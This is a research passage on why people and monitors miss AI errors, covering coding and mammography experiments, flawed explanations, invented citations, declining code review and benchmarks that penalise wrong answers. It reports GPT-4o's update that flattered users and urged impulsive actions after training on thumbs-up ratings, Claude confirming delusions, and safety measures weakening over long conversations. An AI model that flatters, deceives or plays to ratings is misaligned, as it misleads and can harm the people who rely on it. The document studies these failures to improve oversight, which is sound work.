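In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a visible failure had no overall effect on how often participants fixed silent defects. They fixed 39% of the defects that came before a visible failure in the same round of three tasks, and 40% of those that came after one. In interviews before the experiment, though, one person had said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it", which suggested that a visible failure might remind people to check.

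That comparison is confounded. Each participant did two rounds with the conditions in the same order, so half of the "before" tasks came in the second round, after everyone had seen a failure in the first.

Timing may matter more. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after adjustment for task difficulty. But the 1 of 11 comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

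If the pattern is real, one success can undo the effect of a failure. Most outputs of a good system are correct, so a silent error would usually occur after people had relaxed again.

### Errors in an explanation

An explanation gives people something to check even when they can't test the answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one case each. Each case came with a picture, a short text, and an AI model's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable, along with step-by-step reasoning for the verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers had planted one type of error in the rest.

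| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust was lower where people reported more errors, and almost all of the drop came from those who noticed an error. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, average trust was 1.99 for those who reported an error and 3.12 for those who didn't. The second figure is close to the 3.23 average for sound reasoning. The researchers couldn't control who noticed the error, so some people may have reported one because they already distrusted the model.

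Missing steps were the hardest errors for readers to notice, and also the most common type in the reasoning of six AI models that the team examined. When the same models looked for the planted errors, they detected 30% to 68% of the missing steps and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. An AI checker would therefore tend to miss the same type of error as the reader. Some readers, though, may have thought the missing step too obvious to state.

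A confident tone reduced the share of people who reported an error from 47% to 41% and left their trust unchanged. These percentages appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may be a fall in false alarms. But the effect was largest for missing steps, which people already noticed least.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, high school graduates judged answers to science and mathematics questions that most of them couldn't solve. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong. The study had five groups of 25 people, which differed in what came with each answer.

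| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

The last column measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved this, but in their own figures the model's full reasoning did equally well. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation (47%) and lowest with the two-sided arguments (41%), which also led people to accept the fewest wrong answers. Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgments, and the main text reports no significance tests, so differences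 of a few points could easily be chance.

People judged the model's answers less accurately when they found its full reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't find the reasoning helpful.

Knowing the subject did help. When answers came without an explanation, 29% of those people accepted were wrong if they had said they knew the solution immediately, compared with 54% if they had said they couldn't solve the problem. If a familiar topic means one the user knows well, this counts against claim (b), that monitors miss more errors where trust is high. But people who said they knew the solution also had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may itself have helped them.

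### Steady reliability and rare errors

Psychologists studied similar failures long before language models existed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people operate a flight simulator while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. The participants steered, managed the fuel and tried to catch any malfunction the system missed. The system's reliability stayed high, stayed low or switched between the two every ten minutes.

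When people had other work to do, after about 20 minutes they caught substantially fewer of the system's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When their only task was to watch for malfunctions, they caught failures very efficiently in both cases. So complacency depended on having other work to do, which is often why people use AI.

Errors also become rarer as a system improves, and people may miss a larger share of rare errors. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that the searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. At these rates, people still miss fewer targets in total when targets are rare, about 3 per 1,000 images compared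 with 35 when they are common.

Fleck and Mitroff found the same pattern with 20 young adults, but attributed much of it to rushed answers. Half the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Images containing a target | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When participants could correct their responses, the rarity of targets had no statistically significant effect, although ten people are too few to rule out a small one. Many participants had seen the target but had already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity would matter as much in slower work, and cited a study of radiologists that found no significant effect.

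Other results suggest that haste isn't the whole explanation. Wolfe's team found that miss rates stayed fairly high even when people were penalized for answering too quickly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

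### When a computer aid misses a cancer

In breast cancer screening, people use software to help them find cancers that are rare among the women screened. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a trained reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. In a British trial with 50 readers, one such program made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers caught on average.

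*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) then examined what happened when the software failed. Twenty readers used the software on 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which it had missed. Another 19 readers examined the same cases without it. The table shows the share of cancers for which each group recalled the patient.

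| What the software had marked | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| The cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Only other areas | 53% | 66% |
| Nothing | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 52% | 68% |

The gap was widest for cancers on mammograms with no marks, perhaps because readers took the lack of marks as reassurance. Six of the cancers may have been impossible to see on the images. Excluding those six, readers caught 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

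Even without the software's help, readers caught only 46% of the cancers it left unmarked and 90% of those it marked correctly. The same cancers were hard for both people and software, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of two programs that fail on the same inputs. The software seems to have increased the overlap between its misses and the readers' by influencing the readers.

The evidence for that influence is limited because the researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. They added the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. Readers with the software also did somewhat worse on the cancers it marked correctly, a difference that wasn't statistically significant but could mean the groups differed in other ways. Still, *The message matters*, a later study of such software, cites other experiments in which people missed more cancers when an aid failed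 than when they had no aid.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, avoided the problem of different groups by reanalyzing the British trial, in which every reader saw every case both with and without the software. They estimated that the software raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less skilled readers, but lowered detection of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points among the six most skilled. Neither effect was visible in the trial's average. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data.

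Newer AI can have the same effect. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British readers with a median of 14 years' experience examined 60 mammograms alone, then again with AI six weeks later. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median share they caught fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that their gaze also paused slightly less often on these cases.

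But on 14 normal mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged, the readers raised fewer false alarms with the AI than without it. All the readers used the AI in the second round, so a general shift towards recalling fewer patients could explain part of both results. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience working with AI and that the study tested only one company's product.

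These test sets contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would, so they can't show that the aids do harm overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, which used 150 mammograms, readers distinguished cancers from normal cases better on average when they had AI support. An aid can improve readers' average performance and still make them more likely to miss the cancers it misses.

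### Skill and stakes

More skilled people tend to catch more errors. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that programming skill protected people more than familiarity with the tool.

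Skill only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. Inside Precision Medicine describes an experiment in which radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong instead of right, accuracy fell from almost 80% to below 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Skilled people may also have more to lose from a bad aid, because they would have caught some of the hard cases without it. That would fit Povyakalo and colleagues' result for the six best readers.

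People also say they check more when the stakes are high. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said of important tasks, "I will not directly use the output the AI gives me". After the experiment, a programmer explained that the tasks "felt low stakes" and didn't seem to deserve more effort. If people really do check more when the stakes are high, that weakens claim (c), about where harm concentrates.

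The experiment didn't vary the stakes, so it can't confirm what people say about themselves. The mammography studies show that professionals in a high-stakes job can miss errors, but no patient's care depended on their answers in these tests either.

### What improves detection

An intervention improves detection only if people catch more of the wrong answers without a matching rise in false alarms.

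*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites one experiment in which interventions reduced overreliance but didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the AI. In another, showing an AI's confidence scores brought people's trust closer to its accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. In the paper's own experiment, people shown two-sided arguments accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

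The correction key in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment has stronger support. Among people who could use it, corrections cut the miss rate for the rarest targets from 27% to 10%, while false alarms stayed below 0.1%. Letting people take back a decision helps when they realize their mistake a moment too late, but not when they never notice it.

It is hard to make errors less rare without side effects. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. AI could also remove the clearly normal cases before a person sees the rest. But Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half of all screening mammograms would raise the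 share of the remaining scans with cancer only from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

Feedback on one's own mistakes looks more promising. Between the two rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had done. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, while their average confidence barely changed (4.17 to 4.09). They didn't add checks more often, but they recognized 54% of the defects through targeted tests, up from 31%. However, everyone received feedback, so practice could explain some of the gain. One participant also began to suspect "a trap in the questions", which people are less likely to do in ordinary work.

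*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes handing control back to the operator from time to time as a well-established remedy for complacency. An AI user could apply this by occasionally doing a routine task by hand. But the evidence comes from operators of automated equipment, and checking a written answer is a different activity.

Visual explanations may help radiologists. A summary of *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports that six radiologists showed automation bias in 36% of cases designed to test for it, and in about 17% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image its advice was based on. These cases alone can't show whether the radiologists also rejected more good advice.

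Giving an AI checker a list of error types produced the largest gain in detection without adding false alarms. In Park and colleagues' study, the checker detected 31% of the missing steps with a general instruction to find errors and 79% with the list. It wrongly flagged 20% of the sound explanations in both cases. An instruction to look only for missing steps raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%.

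The programmers' results suggest that specific instructions might help people too. Participants who tested for a risk specific to the task fixed 26 of 40 silent defects, while nearly all of those who ran only general checks left the defect in. But the participants who ran specific tests may have been better programmers who already knew what to test, and neither team tried giving people a list of likely errors.

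## Records from systems in use

Records from ordinary use contain only the errors that somebody found:

recorded errors = errors that occurred × chance that someone finds them

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 absurd answers and 400 plausible wrong ones. If users report 60% of the absurd answers and 3% of the plausible ones, the company's log will contain 60 absurd errors and 12 plausible ones. Plausible errors make up 80% of the total but only 17% of the log. Collecting more reports won't correct this imbalance, because the proportions stay the same.

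This selection problem is worst where people rely on answers most, because they find fewer of the errors there.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

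Before the launch, the new model did well on fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

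User ratings were a poor check on this update because they had also helped to train it. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and its early assessment was that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also looked at thumbs-up rates, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it whether or not its answers were good.

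The case doesn't show that the failure depended on trust. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, not that they acted on it without checking. A simpler explanation is that nobody had included a test for sycophancy, and testers can miss a problem they don't test for whether or not people trust the system. The problem came to light within days, possibly because the model's behavior had changed so abruptly. If ChatGPT had always flattered people this much, users might have had less reason to complain.

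OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to let users opt in to early testing. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. This change should help with advice people later regret, but not with errors they never discover.

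### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked "more reliably in common, short exchanges". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. The classifier that blocks harmful content also sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds.

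The statement gives no failure rates and no measure of trust, so the conclusion depends on what is used as a stand-in for trust. If people trust AI most on common tasks, the statement counts against the hypothesis, because the safeguards worked best in common exchanges. But someone who has exchanged hundreds of messages with a chatbot about their life probably trusts it more than someone who has asked it one question. In that case, the safeguards were weakest where trust was high. Conversation length alone could also explain the failures, if safety training loses its effect as the text grows. Comparing trusting users' long conversations with those of skeptical users would help separate the effect of trust from that of length.

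OpenAI has since reported, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. It later tested giving the model summaries of safety-relevant context, to help it recognize risks that become clear only over time. On GPT-5.5 Instant, this improved safe responses by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI has also described new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. The reported percentages are relative improvements on the company's own tests, so they don't show how many failures remain in use.

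### Claude conversations that users liked

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The table gives the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the study.

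| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user hands over moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. The screening model missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations that showed moderate or severe signs of a problem. The second model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so this test counts confusing moderate with severe as agreement. Claude models were also judging Claude's own conversations, and they may accept the same false claims that Claude made in them.

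Moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health. Software development, the most common task at about 40% of use, had one of the lowest rates, below 1%.

This study tried to measure trust, which is unusual for a study of real use. The rating model checked transcripts for signs that users depended on Claude, were emotionally attached to it or treated it as an authority. Disempowerment potential was more common where these signs were stronger, and so was evidence that users had adopted a false belief or acted on Claude's advice. However, some of this correlation comes from the definitions, because handing decisions over to Claude counts both as potential distortion of actions and as a sign of dependence. The same model also rated disempowerment potential and the signs of trust from the same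 transcript.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average in all three categories. Ratings fell below average when users appeared from the transcript to have adopted a distorted value judgment or acted against their values. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

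This is direct evidence that user ratings can fail to catch errors that the user believes. The contrast with the other two categories is weaker evidence, because users' expressions of regret often helped identify those cases, so low ratings were to be expected. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users, and a thumbs-up for a long conversation might be for a part that was fine.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses, sampled 32 answers to each and used the reward model to score them. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share that were disempowering, whereas choosing by raw user ratings might have increased it. Anthropic notes that its safeguards mostly work on single exchanges and may miss patterns that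 develop over time.

### More code and less human review

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, while human review declined.

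| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. It should have risen if less checking had let many more serious defects through. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. AI was writing most of the company's code by then, so human checking had decreased on a common task without a visible rise in failures. The researchers interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

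Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, so reverts don't count errors that nobody notices. For example, the revert rate would stay at 2% of all changes if the share of defective changes rose from 5% to 8% while the share of those defects that developers noticed and reverted fell from 40% to 25%. The researchers acknowledge that reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems, and that rapid growth in pull requests dilutes the share that are reverts. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8 on the same estimate.

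The fall in human review measures reliance, but trust may not have caused it. Pull requests had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half. Among changes by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. Reviewers seem to have been overloaded rather than especially trusting of AI. The automated reviewers may also have caught what people no longer looked for, so it isn't clear that any monitor failed.

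Open-source projects show a similar but less clear decline in review with AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories from AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster than those from core members. Neither result shows how many errors got through.

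### Delayed checks on code

A delayed check looks for errors in work that has already passed review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 4,505 merged pull requests written by AI coding agents. Within 30 days, 4.5% of them had a follow-up fix that the researchers could verify. The odds of such a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same repositories. Reviewers may therefore have let more defects through in the agents' work, even if few of those changes were reverted. But developers may also have examined the agents' code more closely after merging it.

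*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of open-source repositories, found by contrast that developers reverted changes by Anthropic's Claude Code 32% less often than human ones. When a person fixed a bug, Claude Code had made the previous change to that file only a third as often as its share of all changes would predict. This bug measure excludes bugs that agents fix themselves, and the evidence on how often they do so is mixed.

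Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the outcome. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 854,139 lines of code and compared 88 ways of analyzing how long they lasted. In 15 of 22 analyses across repositories, developers changed lines written by Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, sooner than human ones. That difference remained in only three analyses after accounting for how often lines in the same repository change together. Code from agents under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Xia and Miller had earlier found more defect-fixing changes in AI code, but Rahman and colleagues show that this result depends on how researchers classify a change's purpose. Long survival is also ambiguous, since a line can last because it works or because nobody has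 looked at it.

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by inspecting the code itself. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found that AI-written changes introduced more correctness and security issues than they fixed, but removed slightly more "code smells" (signs that code will be hard to maintain) than they added. The study compares the problems AI added with those it removed, so it doesn't show whether human programmers would have done better.

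### Invented references in scientific papers

The most direct measurements of missed errors come from scientific references, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references never match a database entry, so the researchers measured how much the unmatched share had risen since before chatbots were widely used. They attributed the increase to invented references and estimated that there were 146,932 of them in four collections of papers in 2025.

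Two sets of human checks missed most of the invented references they received. Moderators at the preprint site arXiv let through an estimated 78.8% of those in submitted manuscripts. In biology preprints that journals later published, an estimated 85.3% remained in the published version. These are strictly miss rates, but arXiv's moderators don't set out to check reference lists. The journal figure also leaves out preprints that were never published, so it may overstate the share of invented references that reviewers miss.

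An audit of biomedical papers, summarized in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. Some of these references may come from deliberate fraud rather than AI errors.

Automated audits also make mistakes. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced to a source. A later version corrected this and warned that software reading a PDF can corrupt a genuine identifier and make it look invented. Comparing results with an earlier period, as Zhao and colleagues did, removes the effect of such errors as long as their rate stays constant.

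An author who cites an invented paper can't have opened it, so these references are also evidence of reliance. The rate of reliance is unknown, because nobody recorded how many invented references authors found and deleted. Small teams and authors with few earlier publications were more likely to include invented references, so inexperience or a lack of people to check the work may explain the errors just as well as trust in AI does.

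Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. If one reference in a list of 40 is invented, a reader who checks five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it, and a reader who finds only real ones may trust the rest. Familiar names could add to that trust. Real researchers named as authors in invented references had published 69% more than those named in comparable real references.

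The results by journal give little support to the idea that more errors remain where trust is high. If readers trust the most influential journals most, those journals should have had more invented references, but the top tenth by influence had markedly fewer. Across the broad middle range, a journal's influence had no clear relationship to its rate of invented references.

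## Weighting evaluations by trust and harm

Most tests of monitors count each error in the test set once. This is enough to predict harm only if people are equally likely to act on every missed error and each error does the same damage. Otherwise, an evaluator has to decide how much each error should count:

weighted miss rate = Σ (weight × missed) / Σ weight

The sums run over the errors in the test set, and "missed" is 1 for an error the monitor did not flag and 0 for one it caught. If every weight is 1, the result is the ordinary miss rate.

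### Four ways to weight a test

In the earlier example, an AI system made 40 errors on familiar questions and 60 on unfamiliar ones. Monitor A missed 70% of the first group and 20% of the second. Suppose Monitor B catches 60% of the errors in each group. It misses 16 familiar errors and 24 unfamiliar ones, 40 in total, the same as Monitor A. But people would act on 24 of the errors that Monitor B misses, compared with 30 for Monitor A, so Monitor B leads to 20% less harm.

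The table shows how the choice of weights affects the comparison. The first row assumes that the evaluator collected 50 errors of each kind.

| Weighting | Familiar share of weight | Monitor A misses | Monitor B misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every test error equally | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| By frequency of use | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| By use and reliance | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Also by stakes, unfamiliar errors 1.5 times as harmful | 50% | 45% | 40% |
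| Also by stakes, unfamiliar errors 3 times as harmful | 33% | 37% | 40% |

With equal weights, the result depends on which errors the evaluator happened to collect. Weighting by use corrects this, as long as the weights match each group's share of the errors. Weighting the familiar questions by their 80% share of the answers instead would put Monitor A's miss rate at 60%, which is far too high.

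With reliance included, the result shows how much harm each monitor lets through. Without a monitor, people would act on 60 errors. Monitor A lets through half of that harm, and Monitor B lets through 40%. The overconfident error rate from the comparison of safety classifiers is a cruder weighting because it counts every mistake made with over 90% confidence equally and ignores the rest.

Monitor A becomes the better choice if acting on an unfamiliar error does more than 2.25 times as much harm as acting on a familiar one, even though people rely on unfamiliar answers less.

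### Penalties for wrong answers

A model can also avoid giving people wrong answers by admitting when it doesn't know. Most benchmarks discourage this because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so guessing can only raise the score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong.

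They propose stating a confidence target, t, with each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than t, the target. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. On average, a model with a 95% chance of being right gains half a point by answering, one with a 90% chance breaks even, and one with an 80% chance loses a point. A target of zero removes the penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

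Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in exams and statistics, but test designers have rarely told the model what the penalty is. Kalai and colleagues argue that basing the penalty on real harm would be impractical, because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. If the instructions state the penalty, testers can grade objectively even when its size is arbitrary.

The proposal doesn't mention reliance, but an evaluator could use reliance to set the target. Suppose a right answer gains users 1 point whether or not they check it, and a wrong answer loses them 10 points if they act on it unchecked and nothing if they check it first. If 90% of people act without checking, a wrong answer loses 9 points on average, which corresponds to a target of 0.9. If only 40% do, the average loss is 4 points and the target falls to 0.8. The model would have to be surer of its answers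 to questions whose answers people check less often.

A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice and declines to answer if its two answers disagree. The researchers tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions.

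Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered all four models' scores. Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61 because the safeguard withheld right answers as well as wrong ones. When the prompt included the scoring rules for errors and abstentions, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. The zero-penalty result is less informative because the researchers used a different safeguard there, which picked the better of two answers.

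With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. The safeguard can't catch a wrong answer that the model repeats, but that answer is still penalized. Kalai and colleagues note that people rarely state a confidence target in ordinary prompts. The method therefore tests whether a model can follow a target, not whether it would choose a sensible one on its own.

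### How far benchmarks have changed

At least one public leaderboard now penalizes wrong answers. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, in November 2025. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0, which is equivalent to a target of 0.5. The total can range from −100 to 100, and the leading models scored only slightly above zero at launch. Gemini 4 Carbon led the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

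But a penalty of 1 is mild. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies it got about 22% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would score about −130. The model might have declined more questions if the instructions had stated that penalty.

Other tests have tried different rules, with mixed results:

- *I-CALM* (2026) states the scoring in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.4 and a wrong answer costs 1, so answering pays only above 70% confidence.
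- *VB* (2026), a test of reasoning about images, gives 0.25 for abstaining. A right answer earns the model's stated confidence, but a wrong one earns zero at any confidence, so a model that answers does best by always stating 100%.
- *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer costs 1 at full confidence and 0.25 at 50%, and a model does best on average by stating its true confidence.

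Some researchers have applied the penalty during training. When the confidence target rose in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a model trained on stated targets declined more questions, while one trained only to answer correctly hardly changed its behavior.

These are still exceptions. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that four of the most influential benchmarks, including MMLU, give no credit for declining to answer. He also rescored published results for eight older models and found that their rankings depended on the size of the penalty for wrong answers. GPT-4o was second on accuracy but sixth with a penalty of 1. OpenAI's o1-preview led with a penalty of 1 but fell to fifth with a penalty of 2. Always abstaining would have beaten all eight models at both penalties, although nobody would want to use such a model.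 Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties, along with each model's abstention rate.

### Severity weights in medicine

Scoring "I don't know" as zero treats not answering as harmless. In medicine it is often harmful, because failing to recommend an urgent test can be as dangerous as recommending the wrong drug. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark that counts both kinds of mistake. It has 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists in ten fields, and ten variants of each.

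For every case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions. An AI system makes an error if it recommends an inappropriate action or leaves out an appropriate one. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for one action with a weight of 24, two with a weight of 8 and eight with a weight of 1. An answer that omits only the most important action gets half of the weighted credit, even though it includes ten of the eleven actions. Omitting all eight minor actions instead would leave only three, but the answer would get 83% of the credit.

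The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, while doing nothing could have caused it in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are easy to overlook because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one to a person who trusts it.

The benchmark measures what could happen if a doctor treated the advice as a complete plan, so its percentages are not rates of actual harm. It weights errors by stakes but assumes full reliance in every case. The language model that graded the answers also often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it but didn't state it.

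In the team's own trial, 101 physicians each worked through six cases, with access to AI on some of them. AI help improved their plans, but they often left out the AI's good recommendations. The trial is evidence that these physicians relied too little on correct advice. Weighting missed errors requires a different figure, the share of wrong recommendations that physicians would have adopted.

*IatroBench* (2026) also scores harm from omissions, on a scale from 0 to 4. On one scenario about reducing the harm from a risky behavior, GPT-5.2 scored 4 while the other five models scored 2 or lower, a difference that an average could easily hide. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses a panel of language models instead of physicians to make such tests cheaper. The panel could share blind spots with the models it grades, so a developer would still need physicians to check a sample of its ratings.

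### Measuring reliance

To weight missed errors by reliance, an evaluator needs to know how often people act on wrong answers that the monitor missed. This rate should include people who check the answer, find nothing wrong and go ahead. Most of the programmers who left silent defects in their code did this.

The most direct measurement comes from planting known errors in answers of each kind and recording how many people act on them. With 200 independent trials in each group and a true rate of 90%, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. But researchers can't let a patient act on a planted error, and people in an experiment may suspect that some answers are deliberately wrong.

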